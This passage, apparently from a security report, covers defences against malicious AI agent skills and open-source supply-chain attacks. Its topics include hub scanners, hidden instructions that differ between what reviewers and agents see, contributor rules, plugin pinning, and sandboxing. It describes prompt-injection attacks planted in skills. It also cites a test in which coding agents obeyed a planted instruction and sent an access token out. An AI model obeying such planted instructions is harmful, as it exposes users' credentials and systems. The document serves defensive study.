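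Other scans have also flagged many more skills than were confirmed malicious. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, found critical issues in 13.4% of 3,984 skills but confirmed malicious payloads in only 76 cases. At most about one in seven of the skills with critical issues was confirmed malicious.

### Whether anyone heeds the warnings

No published study seems to have measured whether a warning on a hub changes what users install. Koc and colleagues cite research in which engineers routinely ignored or suppressed warnings from code analysis tools. Users of skill hubs might do the same, especially if they see warnings on half of the skills they look at.

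The small firm Workloft read through SkillSpector's warnings and found that nearly all of the 15 skills the scanner advised against were official vendor plugins (Churchill, 2026, *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*). In a larger scan, the firm reviewed 276 high or critical findings (Alfred and Bob, 2026, *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*). Only seven were accurate, and none identified a malicious skill. The firm ran SkillSpector without its language model, which probably made it less precise. SkillSpector did block 9 of 10 malicious skills that the firm had planted.

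Workloft kept the scanner and now gets alerts only for findings that nobody has reviewed. A hub could do the same for skill updates, so that moderators don't have to dismiss the same harmless finding with every release.

ClawHub's review process often overrules its scanners. ClawScan gave a clean verdict to 41% of the skills that SkillSpector flagged and 35% of those that VirusTotal flagged. These verdicts could be correct, or they could repeat the benchmark failures in which language models identified a threat and then dismissed it. Without human labels, nobody can tell whether correct or mistaken verdicts are more common.

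ClawHub could measure how users respond to verdicts fairly easily, because it rescans skills daily and counts downloads. It could compare a skill's downloads before and after its verdict changes from clean to suspicious, using similar skills whose verdicts didn't change as a control.

### Malicious skills that stayed available

ClawHub introduced screening after ClawHavoc. Unit 42 examined the hub between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the screening hadn't blocked.

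Two skills posed as assistants for users of TradingView, a financial charting service, and installed software that steals data from Macs. One had passed ClawHub's audit, and the other had no verdict. Unit 42 notes that they used much the same installation lure as the more than 300 skills in ClawHavoc, so this kind of attack was already known. The account published both only on 17 May, so they had not been on ClawHub since February.

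A third skill, omnicogg, is the clearest failure of moderation. The security company JFrog publicly disclosed it in March, but users could still download it in mid-May, at least six weeks later. It contacted a server already known from earlier attacks. VirusTotal rated the skill clean. Unit 42's text describes ClawScan's audit as still in review, while its screenshot shows a pass. Better detection wouldn't have been necessary by then, because acting on JFrog's disclosure would have been enough. (Unit 42 doesn't mention whether JFrog also reported the skill to ClawHub directly.)

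The other two skills misused agents for financial gain. One was presented as a financial adviser and directed users to products through links that paid its publisher. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency for a token launch in which the operator could buy first, at the lowest price. Antivirus engines aren't designed to recognise either scheme, so a reviewer has to check who benefits from the instructions.

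OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so readers can't calculate a miss rate from the five. Its parent company also sells protection against such skills, but the skills were real. The *Technical Report* (2026) on the study by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describes a similar delay, with at least eight manually confirmed malicious skills still public on ClawHub when it appeared.

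Unit 42 recommends checking the publisher, reading the source files line by line, and comparing an installed skill's network connections with its documentation. The omnicogg case also suggests that hubs should respond to a public disclosure by suspending the skill until someone has reviewed it. A hub should display a pass only when its scanners have processed the whole package.

### What a person sees and what the agent receives

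VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 skills submitted to the service. VirusTotal classified 6,637 of them (18.5%) as malicious, and 62% of those contained no malicious code, only harmful instructions in prose.

In 90 of the malicious skills (1.4%), the text a person would see in a browser or editor differed from what the agent received. VirusTotal calls this a lower bound, because it counted a skill only when its own analysis had flagged the hidden part. Some of the 90 were demonstrations with harmless or placeholder payloads.

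The harmful text in most of the malicious skills was visible to anyone who opened the files, though it might have looked routine. Careful reading would therefore help against far more of these skills than tools for finding hidden text would. Those tools are still worth having because the checks are simple. VirusTotal recommends reviewing the raw file instead of the displayed page, reading to the end, and removing invisible characters before a scanner or language model processes the text.

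It also advises agent products to stop skills from changing memory files or instruction files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, without the user's explicit approval. Text a skill wrote there can keep influencing the agent after the user deletes the skill, so a hub can't fully undo the damage by removing the skill. VirusTotal gives no count of skills that do this, because legitimate skills often mention the same files and simple rules couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

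The 18.5% isn't an estimate of the share of hub skills that are malicious, because submissions to a malware service aren't a random sample and the labels come from VirusTotal's own analysis. A much larger scan, described by Paubox, found a far lower rate. It covered 60,000 different skills in March 2026 and almost 900,000 by May. The number judged malicious rose from around 600 to more than 3,000, but the share fell from about 1% to 0.3%. The later share matches the rate of 1 in 300 that Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* attributes to the security company ESET.

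Antivirus engines had flagged nearly three quarters of the 206 ClawHub skills that ClawScan rated malicious, and such engines mainly detect malicious code. If harmful prose is as common on ClawHub as in VirusTotal's sample (62%), many prose attacks are probably among the skills that ClawScan rated suspicious or clean.

### How hubs act on a verdict

The table combines the scanners that Yang and colleagues found on five hubs with what the hubs are known to do with the results.

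| Hub | Scanners | Effect of a bad verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | VirusTotal, SkillSpector, AI-Infra-Guard, its own rules and ClawScan | Blocks malicious skills and labels suspicious ones |
| skills.sh | Gen Agent Trust Hub, Snyk Agent Scan, Socket | Shows the audit results to users |
| SkillMD | Its own rules, skill-scanner, SkillSpector | Not given |
| SkillsMP | None | No verdicts |
| skills.rest | None | No verdicts |

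Blocking a skill also protects users who would ignore a warning label, but it harms publishers more, and a false alarm takes a legitimate skill away from everyone. ClawHub limits this harm by blocking only the 0.3% of skills rated malicious. If it blocked everything SkillSpector advised against, it would lose nearly half its catalogue.

Hiding a skill from search while moderators examine it is a useful compromise, because few new users would find it and the publisher could have it relisted quickly. Hubs without scanners depend on outside reports. SkillsMP and skills.rest removed malicious skills after Liu and colleagues found and reported them.

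Neither Koc and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues describe an appeals process at any hub. Koc and colleagues say only that ClawHub handles malicious verdicts through its existing moderation and takedown process. With 25,504 skills rated suspicious, publishers need some way to contest a verdict. If publishers appealed 1% of those ratings and each appeal took ten minutes, one moderator could handle them all in about a week.

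A person should decide these appeals, because rerunning the same model could repeat its mistake, and an attacker can appeal too. Some publishers wouldn't need to appeal. The Roku skill's publisher, for example, could describe the extra ways it receives commands, restrict who can use them, and ask for a new scan.

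## Rules on who may contribute and approve

Because reviewers and scanners miss some malicious changes, projects also restrict who may propose changes and whose approval puts them into effect. In April 2024, shortly after the XZ backdoor was discovered, Lins and colleagues considered which of the usual restrictions might have stopped the attack. They describe their answers as speculation, and they expect attackers to have other routes even if projects adopt every remedy on their list. No published experiment seems to have tested these rules since, so the evidence is still mostly a handful of documented attacks and arguments about what each rule would have changed.

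### Two-party review

Under two-party review, two trusted people must agree to a change before it takes effect. SLSA, a framework that grades how well projects protect their software from tampering, requires this only at the highest of its four levels. SLSA's *Source* defines a trusted person as a human whom the project has authorised to propose and approve changes. A change submitted by a trusted person needs approval from one other trusted person, while a change from anyone else needs approval from two. They must approve the final version, including any edits made during the review.

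The *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026) from OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's security initiative, is less strict. It requires approval from one human other than the author, and only at Level 3, which is for code projects with many regular users. An AI reviewer's approval doesn't count under either standard. A skill collection with little code may fall only under Level 1, the one level that covers non-code projects. Level 1 requires multi-factor login and a block on direct commits to the main branch, but not another person's approval.

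Code hosts can enforce such rules. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains how a project can require a set number of approvals, cancel them when the contributor adds something new, and require someone else to approve the last addition. By default, these rules don't apply to administrators. A project worried about patient attackers should change that setting, since one may become an administrator. For its own projects, GitLab similarly requires everyone to submit changes to protected branches for approval.

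A project with a single maintainer can't follow a rule that a second person must approve each change before it is merged. At XZ in 2022, the obvious candidate to be Lasse Collin's second reviewer was Jia Tan. If the rule had been in force after Jia Tan became a maintainer, Collin would have had to approve each of his changes, which might have delayed the backdoor. But part of the backdoor was in a release archive that Jia Tan prepared alone, and a rule about merging doesn't cover archives. The rule would probably have stopped the Amazon Q attack if it had also applied to the automation whose access token the attacker used.

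Hubs have no second approver. Hiring reviewers would be expensive but feasible for a company, while volunteers couldn't handle the workload. ClawHub had about 67,000 skills at the end of May 2026, after nearly doubling in 91 days earlier that year. That growth suggests roughly 370 new skills a day. If two people each spent ten minutes on every new skill, the hub would need about 15 full-time reviewers on duty every day, not counting the work of reviewing updates.

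### How much a second approval adds

If each reviewer catches 30% of planted instructions, two reviewers working independently both miss one with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so together they catch 51%. If they miss exactly the same instructions, together they still catch 30%.

Real reviewers are probably somewhere in between. If half of all planted instructions are blatant and half are subtle, and each reviewer catches 60% of the blatant ones and none of the subtle ones, each still catches 30% overall, but two together catch only 42%. An attacker who planted only subtle instructions would get past both reviewers every time.

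A second approver whom the attacker controls adds nothing. Under SLSA's rule, the protection therefore depends on who submits the change:

| Who submits the change | Honest people who must approve | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 2 | 51% |
| An attacker who has become a maintainer | 1 | 30% |
| The same attacker, with a second account that is also a maintainer | 0 | 0% |

The XZ attack shows a gap in OpenSSF's weaker rule, which requires one approval from somebody other than the author. Jia Tan merged a feature by Hans Jansen on which the backdoor later depended. Lins and colleagues report that Jansen also pressed Linux distributions to adopt the malicious release, so the two accounts probably belonged to the same operation. The merge still satisfies OpenSSF's rule, because Jansen wrote the feature and Jia Tan approved it. SLSA's rule would have required a second trusted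 reviewer, because Jansen had no trusted role.

Projects can improve these odds by choosing a second reviewer with a different background and by telling both reviewers what to look for. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, asking people to look for security issues raised detection of one flaw by more than adding a second reviewer does in any of these examples.

### Owners and separate pull requests for instruction files

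On GitHub, a project can list the people responsible for particular files in a file called CODEOWNERS. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, GitHub then asks an owner to review any pull request that changes those files, and the project can require the owner's approval. Reviewers in the census often discussed the code and ignored the instructions, but a named owner is at least asked to review them.

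When a file has several owners, approval from any one of them is enough. The CODEOWNERS file also needs an owner of its own, or somebody could change the list without the owners' agreement. GitHub reads the list from the branch that the pull request would merge into, so a stranger can't appoint a new owner to approve that same pull request.

GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a newer setting for projects that want more than one approval. The setting lets a project require a chosen number of approvals from a chosen team for changes to particular files or folders. GitHub's example is two approvals from the security team for changes to login code. A project could apply the same rule to AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and its skills folder. Finding a team is difficult, however, because many instruction files have only one contributor.

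Requiring separate pull requests for instruction changes would complement named owners by making it clear that an approval covers the instructions. A short script could enforce this by checking the list of changed files. However, neither OpenSSF's guidance nor SLSA includes this requirement, and the experiment by di Biase and colleagues gives little reason to expect that it would catch more attacks. It would also be inconvenient, because most instruction edits in the census came with changes to other files. Some of these changes belong together, such as a new test command that needs both a script and a line in AGENTS.md. I would start with named owners and require separation only if the owners find that they overlook instruction edits in large changes.

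### Limits on new accounts

After ClawHavoc, ClawHub seems to have raised its minimum account age from one week to 14 days, the figure in an error message listed in a user's guide to publishing on ClawHub. Either limit makes an honest newcomer wait a short time and hinders an attacker little more than that, because any number of accounts can age at the same time.

Limiting how many new skills each account can publish would do more against mass uploads. With a cap of five per week, the 12 accounts that Antiy linked to ClawHavoc could have published only 60 skills in the first week. The attackers could have registered more accounts, but that takes some work, and a burst of similar new accounts is a warning sign.

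GitHub introduced several limits on pull requests in 2026, mainly to control low-quality contributions. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) describes settings that let a project accept pull requests only from existing collaborators or turn them off. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) describes a milder option, which caps how many pull requests a user without write access can have open at once. Maintainers can exempt people they trust.

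These caps wouldn't hinder a patient attacker, who needs only one good pull request at a time. GitHub also plans to lift the cap automatically based on signals such as an older account or an earlier merged pull request, according to its *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Jia Tan would have qualified within months. The exemption is a reasonable way to manage a queue, but a project shouldn't treat it as a security check.

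Vouch, a tool by the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, replaces numerical limits with personal recommendations. Willison's *Vouch* (2026) quotes Hashimoto's explanation that nobody can contribute until an existing contributor vouches for them, and that contributors can also "denounce" bad users to block them. Each project decides what earns a recommendation. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* adds that projects can combine their lists, so trust earned in one can count in another. Combined lists could quickly spread warnings about attackers, but they could also spread mistakes. OSS-Fuzz made this kind of mistake when it accepted XZ's judgement of Jia Tan.

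### Waiting periods and identity checks

A waiting period sets a minimum time between someone's first contribution and their right to merge changes. It would have stopped the event-stream attacker from taking over by email, at least for a while. Jia Tan was merging changes 14 months after his first patch, so a one-year rule would have made no difference and a two-year rule would have delayed him by about ten months. During that time Collin would have gone without the help he needed. At Level 3, OpenSSF requires projects to have a policy of reviewing people before giving them sensitive permissions, but it doesn't set a waiting period.

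OpenSSF recommends that this review establish who the person is, for example by confirming a link to a known organisation. Debian, whose volunteers assemble a widely used version of Linux, already has a stricter rule. Before it accepts a new package maintainer's signing key, existing maintainers must meet the person, check physical proof of identity, and then sign the key. For projects whose members never meet, Lins and colleagues suggest digital identification when someone is promoted, using a system such as the European Union's eIDAS.

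Checking contributors' identities is the access rule most likely to have stopped Jia Tan, because the attacker would have needed a real person's identity as well as good patches. It might also deter attackers by making prosecution possible, although Lins and colleagues note that the relevant laws are typically not applied to intelligence services. They also list ways around identity checks, including stealing an identity and bribing or threatening someone to lend theirs. A determined government could presumably do one of these.

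Identity checks can harm honest contributors. Maintainers of privacy tools may face repression in some countries if their names become public. A project could reduce that risk by having a foundation check identity documents and publish only the result, though contributors would then have to trust the foundation.

Stronger login methods are easier to introduce, and OpenSSF requires them even at Level 1. They protect against account theft but wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan, who used his own account.

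### Shared maintainership and succession

Collin and Dominic Tarr, the author of event-stream, were each maintaining widely used software largely alone when a stranger offered help. Under shared maintainership, several people control a project, and a succession plan sets out in advance how one of them can leave. A plan for event-stream would have stopped a takeover by email if it had required a second person to agree to the handover, or required Tarr to mark the module as unmaintained when nobody suitable came forward.

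An attempted takeover from around the time of XZ gives some support for this. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, by the heads of the two foundations, Ginn and Arasaratnam, describes a series of similar emails sent under different names. The senders asked to become maintainers of a popular JavaScript project to fix unspecified critical vulnerabilities. The emails went to a council that works across OpenJS projects, and none of the senders got access. A council is harder to wear down than one exhausted volunteer, but these senders had contributed little, so their request was much easier to refuse than Jia Tan's.

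Ginn and Arasaratnam advise projects to have a second developer review even a maintainer's changes and to check periodically whether anyone has met the people with access. They concede that their advice "will not thwart a persistent social engineering attack" and consider support for maintainers the main deterrent.

Lins and colleagues similarly argue that becoming a maintainer should take more than effort. They compare open source to a system in which whoever contributes most gains the most influence, and argue that a well-resourced group can always outwork an individual. They contrast this with the Tor anonymity network, where a few hand-picked people, known personally to the community, run the servers that determine by majority which machines belong to the network. An instruction corpus could adopt Tor's majority rule for approving new maintainers, while leaving ordinary edits to one or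 two people.

Shared maintainership takes time that volunteers may not have, so Lins and colleagues also recommend paying maintainers. Paid maintainers can spend longer on reviews, have less need to give sensitive jobs to people they barely know, and are more expensive to bribe.

### The rules against five attacks

The entries below are judgements about what each rule would have done, and "missed" includes attacks that the rule doesn't cover.

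| Rule | XZ Utils | event-stream | Amazon Q | ClawHavoc | AIR's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party review | Perhaps delayed | Missed, as the new owner could have dropped the rule | Stopped, if it covered automation | Stopped, if the hub had reviewers | Probably missed |
| Named owners for instruction files | Missed | Missed | Missed, as the prompt was in source code | Missed | Perhaps stopped, if the owner questioned the outside page |
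| Separate pull requests | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Limits on new accounts | Missed | Missed | Missed | Delayed | Missed |
| Waiting period before commit rights | Delayed, if over 14 months | Delayed or stopped | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Identity checks | Perhaps stopped | Perhaps stopped | Missed | Perhaps stopped | Missed, as a real company was behind it |
| Shared maintainership and succession | Perhaps stopped | Stopped | Missed | Missed | Missed |

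No rule would have been certain to stop the XZ attack, but two might have, and both apply when a contributor becomes a maintainer. GitHub and ClawHub have been adding limits on newcomers, which take effect much earlier, when a patient attacker is still behaving well.

Rules requiring named owners and separate pull requests for instruction files look weak partly because four of these attacks didn't involve a pull request to an instruction file. The rules would matter more against an attacker who adds one line to a busy project's AGENTS.md, but no public case has yet shown whether they work against that kind of attack.

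### What follows a caught attempt

If a check catches 90% of malicious submissions, an attacker who can make ten attempts without being excluded has about a 65% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Excluding the attacker after the third caught attempt lowers that chance to about 27%, and excluding them after the first lowers it to 10%. Without exclusion, the check would have to catch about 99% of malicious submissions to keep the chance at 10% over ten attempts.

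These figures are for independent attempts, but repeating a trick should become harder once reviewers have seen it and told one another. Reviewers may not have done so in the Minnesota study, when a kernel maintainer gave advice to a contributor using the name "James Bond" after colleagues had recognised the name as false.

According to OpenClaw, ClawHub's moderators can ban accounts or place a publisher on hold, so that later uploads may start out hidden until someone reviews them. Publishers can appeal against a ban. When a scanner blocks a version as malicious, its publisher can download the scan results, fix the skill and upload it again. This is fair to honest publishers, who need to know what went wrong, but blocking an upload does little to hinder an attacker unless a moderator also acts against the account.

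A ban sets an attacker back only by the work needed to replace the banned account. On a hub, the replacement may be a GitHub account that the attacker set up weeks ago, whereas an attacker in Jia Tan's position would lose more than two years of work. Requiring contributors to earn trust over a long time therefore has one advantage against patient attackers, which is that it limits how many times they can try.

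Automatic bans would also affect honest publishers. In the benchmark, skill-vetter wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless skills. At that rate, if errors are independent, an honest publisher with 20 skills has a 73% chance of at least one false alarm. A person should therefore confirm the finding before a publisher is banned.

### The case for distrusting every commit

Two closed meetings in 2025 discussed malicious commits. The first, in March, brought together 18 practitioners from 17 companies. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) reports that one participant assumes any commit may be malicious, and that others agreed. They reasoned that nobody can read intent from a change. A vulnerability may be an attack or a mistake, and it does the same damage either way. If reviewers can't tell whom to trust, they should check everyone's work equally. Participants proposed checks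 by several people, and sandboxes to limit the harm from whatever gets through.

One participant wanted penalties for malicious commits, which is hard to reconcile with the point about intent, because a penalty requires proof of intent. Another thought a contributor's whole history is more informative than any single commit, but Jia Tan's history included hundreds of useful changes and so might not have raised suspicion.

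*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve people from six US government agencies, who met that July, were more divided over how much to trust. Some supported distrusting everything. Participants mentioned organisations that check the identity of every open-source maintainer they rely on, and said that attackers can easily use fake accounts without such safeguards. Others preferred partial trust. They argued that buyers of commercial software know the vendor but can't see how the product was made, while users of open source can see the work but not who did it. On this view, reputation and a visible development process can substitute for a known identity.

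One participant objected that the visible process helps only if somebody watches it, and thought that nobody really does. The census of instruction-file reviews partly supports this. Both meetings were confidential, so the reports don't identify speakers or give the number of people who held each view. They are useful for their arguments but don't show what the profession as a whole believes.

Most volunteer projects could realistically distrust every edit to an instruction file, though not every commit. Most of these files are short and change only occasionally, so two people could read each edit in full, whoever sent it, in a few minutes a month.

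### Honest newcomers and overloaded maintainers

Critics object that strict entry rules keep out the people a project needs. Digital Today's *GitHub limits pull requests to curb low quality code in AI era* reports this complaint about the settings GitHub introduced in February, which can block outsiders altogether and make a first contribution harder. Vouch has a similar problem, because a newcomer who knows nobody in the project has to find someone to vouch for them before showing any work. Losing newcomers also leaves fewer maintainers in a few years, and Jia Tan and right9ctrl exploited projects with one tired maintainer.

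GitHub replies that newcomers can still send a pull request under a cap, and that drafts don't count towards the limit. It also argues that having no cap is worse for everyone, because developers now merge over 90 million pull requests a month, up from about 25 million in January 2023, while a review takes a person as long as ever. In GitHub's announcement, Nicholas Tindle of the AutoGPT project says that the cap has made the team want to review again. If that is typical, limits on volume could improve security indirectly by giving reviewers time to read. But GitHub chose the testimonials for its own product, and it gives no figures on first-time contributors. It could publish how many newcomers got a first pull request merged before and after each project set a cap.

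The objection also concerns maintainers, because every required approval gives them more work. OpenSSF partly answers this by scaling its requirements to a project's size, so a hobby project doesn't need a second approver. This leaves popular projects with one maintainer in the worst position, because they most need a second approver but don't have one. Companies that depend on such a project could lend it a reviewer. Lins and colleagues similarly suggest that companies provide development help when maintainers are overloaded.

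A project can also avoid much of the conflict by leaving ordinary contributions open and applying its strictest rules to granting merge rights and editing instruction files. A newcomer who fixes a bug would hardly notice these rules. Someone seeking the right to merge changes would have to identify themselves and gain the support of several maintainers, and would still need another person's approval to edit AGENTS.md.

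## Rules on what may change after approval

When two maintainers approve a skill, they approve the text they read that day. The skill agents load a month later may be different. Its author may have published a new version. An outside page it relies on may have changed while its own files stayed the same, as in AIR's test. Or it may have a new owner, who inherits everyone who has installed it.

Li and colleagues describe a skill's life as a cycle in which each revision goes back to the hub, while existing users keep relying on the approval they gave to an older version. Several rules try to tie approval more closely to the text that was read.

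### Pinning, and checking the pin

Pinning fixes an installation to one reviewed version. Coding agents mostly do this through marketplaces, which are catalogues that list where to fetch each plugin (a bundle of skills, commands and scripts). A reviewer reads the plugin and records its commit hash, a 40-character fingerprint of the files and their history, in the catalogue. The agent then requests that commit whenever someone installs the plugin. A hash is a better pin than a version number because changing the files always changes the hash, while a repository's owner can attach an old version number to new files.

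Pinning is optional. In a guide to securing Claude Code plugins, Red Hat (2026) warns about updates with no pin or hash. Without either, anyone who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever the repository contains at that moment, so one malicious commit reaches everyone who installs afterwards.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, describes a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI installed pinned plugins. All four requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make them install other code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned, and the user didn't have to click anything.

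The fix is for the agent to check, after fetching a plugin, that the commit on disk matches the pin, and to abandon the installation if it doesn't. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes this as one line of code. The check has to be in the agent because that is where the pin takes effect, so even a careful marketplace can't fully protect its users.

AIR found the flaw in May and told the four companies in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages on 27 September:

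| Agent | Response | What the company told users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Nothing about the fix in the release notes |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August | A changelog line about verifying plugin checkouts |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No changelog entry about such a check |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it | Google moved consumer users to another product in June |

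AIR sells a plugin marketplace and says its customers were not affected, so it had a commercial interest in the story. OpenAI's changelog line is good independent evidence that the flaw was real, at least in Codex.

For three months after Anthropic's fix, users who relied on release notes to decide when to update had no sign that this release mattered. As of 18 September, The Hacker News had found no advisory from any of the four companies and no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) reports that Gemini CLI remains available to people with paid access keys. Their copies presumably still have the flaw.

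A check at installation doesn't cover later changes to the files on the user's computer. Li and colleagues point out that agents read a skill's instructions and scripts from the disk without comparing them with the version the user approved. An agent could store a hash of each file at installation and check the files against those hashes every time it loads the skill. This would take a fraction of a second and would catch any edit that didn't go through an update.

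Pinning does not protect against a skill that was already malicious when the reviewer approved it. The ClawHavoc skills contained harmful instructions from the start, so pinning them would have kept those instructions in place.

### Reviewing each update as a new submission

Users eventually have to move to a newer version. Under this rule, the hub or marketplace keeps serving the approved version when an author uploads a new one. It offers the update only after a reviewer has compared the two versions and approved the changes.

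Projects that accept changes through pull requests already work this way for their own instruction files. ClawHub's scanners check each new release, but no person has to approve it. Companies can also set rules for the agents their staff use. Snowflake, a data company, records in its *Cortex Code changelog* that its coding agent now enforces plugin policy when a user discovers, installs, enables or updates a plugin. An administrator's ban therefore also applies to plugins installed before it.

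Comparing versions makes some attacks much easier to see, such as the three lines an attacker added to a long legitimate skill in the collection studied by Liu and colleagues. But a reviewer who reads only the changes can lose sight of the whole file, so someone should occasionally reread the full text. Reviewers would also miss some harmful updates, just as they miss some harmful first submissions.

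### Instructions kept somewhere else

If a skill directs the agent to a web page and the page changes, neither a pin nor an update review helps, because the skill's files and their hash stay the same. AIR's test worked for this reason. The same problem arises when a skill installs a software package without specifying a version.

A project or hub can deal with this at review. The reviewer lists every outside address and package that the skill uses, then sorts them by purpose. Outside instructions are copied into the skill's folder, where the pin covers them. Packages get an exact version and a hash. If the author insists on keeping instructions on an outside page, the reviewer rejects the skill. The author has to submit an update whenever a copied page changes at its source, which is a nuisance for a tool whose documentation changes every week.

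Anthropic warns about skills that depend on outside content, but no hub seems to ban them. A complete ban would be impractical, because many skills exist to fetch things. Li and colleagues describe a typical one, which extracts text from PDFs and first downloads any that are online. Nobody can bundle a skill with every PDF that a user might want to read. A downloaded document can also contain instructions, and the model has no reliable way to tell them from the skill's own. The rule would have stopped AIR's skill, but it would not stop hostile text in material that the agent fetches as data.

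### New owners and signed records of origin

AIR also reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked from their maintainers through the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents. These figures come only from AIR, as does the figure of 26,000 agents in its earlier test. The route is plausible because many hubs index skills stored on GitHub, so anyone who controls a skill's repository can change the skill.

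Signed records of origin can make a change of owner visible. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) describes two systems that code projects use. With Sigstore, a developer logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived signing key, and signs the release. The signature then goes into a public log. With SLSA provenance, the service that builds a program records who built it, from which source, with which settings and from which other components. Before installation, the user's software checks that the signature is valid and that the record matches the files.

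For a skill, the most useful part to check would be the signer's name. If one person has signed every version so far and someone else signs the next, the agent could stop the update and ask the user to approve the new owner. Event-stream's users had no warning in 2018, and this check would have given them one. A hub could go further and treat every transfer of ownership as a new submission.

Users can't tell from a signature whether the signer is honest or still controls the account. Jia Tan was entitled to sign XZ's releases. In the SolarWinds attack, which Enyedi also discusses, attackers put malicious code into updates that the software company sent to about 18,000 organisations through its trusted, signed channel. A thief who takes over a publisher's login could also sign as that publisher.

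Provenance records might have done more against the XZ backdoor, because part of it was in an archive that didn't match the public repository. A rule that accepted only archives built automatically from the repository would have forced Jia Tan to put that part where others could see it. This kind of check helps less with skills, because they usually have no build step and the harmful sentence is already in the source.

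Enyedi proposes combining signed records with human certification in repositories of reviewed modules, and requiring both developers and AI agents to choose from them. Enyedi bases the proposal on past attacks and on comparisons with existing collections, such as Microsoft's Azure Verified Modules. Enyedi lists large-scale certification as an unsolved problem, and it would be the hardest part for a hub with tens of thousands of skills.

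### Rescanning, removal and notice

ClawHub rescans approved skills daily, in case the skill or the detector has changed. The best result from rescanning comes from Wordfence (2026), which sells security for WordPress websites. It reports that its AI system found a backdoor in an established plugin, with about 20,000 active installations, less than two hours after someone added the backdoor. This is a single success that the company chose to publish, and it involved code in a plugin rather than a skill. Rescanning a skill's files also wouldn't reveal a change to an outside page unless the scanner followed the link and compared the page with an earlier copy.

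Once someone confirms that a skill is malicious, the hub has to stop new installations and then reach the people who already have it. Stopping installations can take only hours, as it did with the Paperclip clones. No hub seems to have published a procedure for reaching existing users, and a hub that only counts installs may not know who they are.

A list of withdrawn versions would avoid that problem. The hub would publish the hashes of malicious versions, and each agent would download the list at startup and disable any skill on it, so the hub wouldn't need to know who its users are. Because hashes identify files by their content, the list would also cover exact copies in other repositories, but not copies with even one character changed.

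Such a list matters most for users who pin a version. If that version turns out to be malicious, the pin keeps them on it after other users have moved to a clean one, so a withdrawal has to override the pin. The agent should also tell the user what the skill could have read, because a stolen password is still compromised after the skill is deleted.

### Limits on what a loaded skill can do

Some malicious skills will get past all of these rules. Limits on the agent's actions can still reduce the harm, because they don't depend on anyone recognising the skill as malicious.

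Li and colleagues use two sets to describe the gap that these limits need to close. *A* contains every action available to the agent, such as reading files, running programs and contacting servers. *D* contains the actions that a skill declares in its description or optional list of tools. A user who approves the skill has looked at *D* but grants *A* in every later session. In December 2025, security researchers demonstrated the consequences by running working ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, through a skill that needed only one approval.

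Declared permissions would narrow the grant to *D* if every agent enforced them, but a skill's author can't currently count on that. Willison (2025) quotes the Agent Skills specification, in which the list of allowed tools is marked as experimental and support for it may vary. Li and colleagues found that Anthropic's own Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, doesn't read the list.

ChatGPT Plugins, an earlier system that OpenAI launched in 2023, had firm limits. Plugins could perform only the operations in a reviewed list, and their code ran on the provider's servers instead of the user's computer. OpenAI closed the system in April 2024 after few developers and users adopted it. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the programming that plugins required and partly to how little they could do. Skills became popular by removing both obstacles, so a hub that fully restored the old limits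 would probably lose many of its skill authors.

Isolation restricts *A* directly. The agent works in a sandbox with access to only certain folders and servers. In August 2026, Codex added limits for each session, boundaries around plugins, and permissions that last for a single turn, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.146.1 Least-Privilege Runtime* (2026). But skills don't have to state what access they need, so users have to guess how tight they can make the sandbox without breaking a legitimate skill.

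The third kind of limit requires the user to confirm risky actions, such as deleting files or sending them to a new address. Red Hat explains that approval at installation isn't enough, because a skill can call a command that runs a script that contacts an outside server, and the user has agreed only to the installation. A prompt before that last step lets the user decide whether to allow it. If prompts appear every few minutes, though, people will probably approve them by habit.

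Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, recommends treating the agent as untrusted code that an attacker may be steering. This means setting limits where the agent can't change them. A line in AGENTS.md that forbids contact with unknown servers isn't enough, because the model may ignore it and a malicious skill may contradict it.

Dhuri tested this difference in October 2026. Three coding agents worked on small programming projects that tempted them to break a rule, for example by using a forbidden address or obeying an instruction planted in the project's material. Some runs had a 278-word rules file, some had no file, and some had a neutral file of the same length. In the runs with the rules file or no file, a gate between the agent and a test service blocked and logged requests to forbidden addresses. The gate was an ordinary filter with no language model.

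The agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 steps behind the gate, three times without the rules and twice with them. The gate blocked all 11 requests. Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the test service in 7 of 45 runs, although the service refused three of them. In 2 of 15 runs, the agent sent an access token to an address in the planted instruction.

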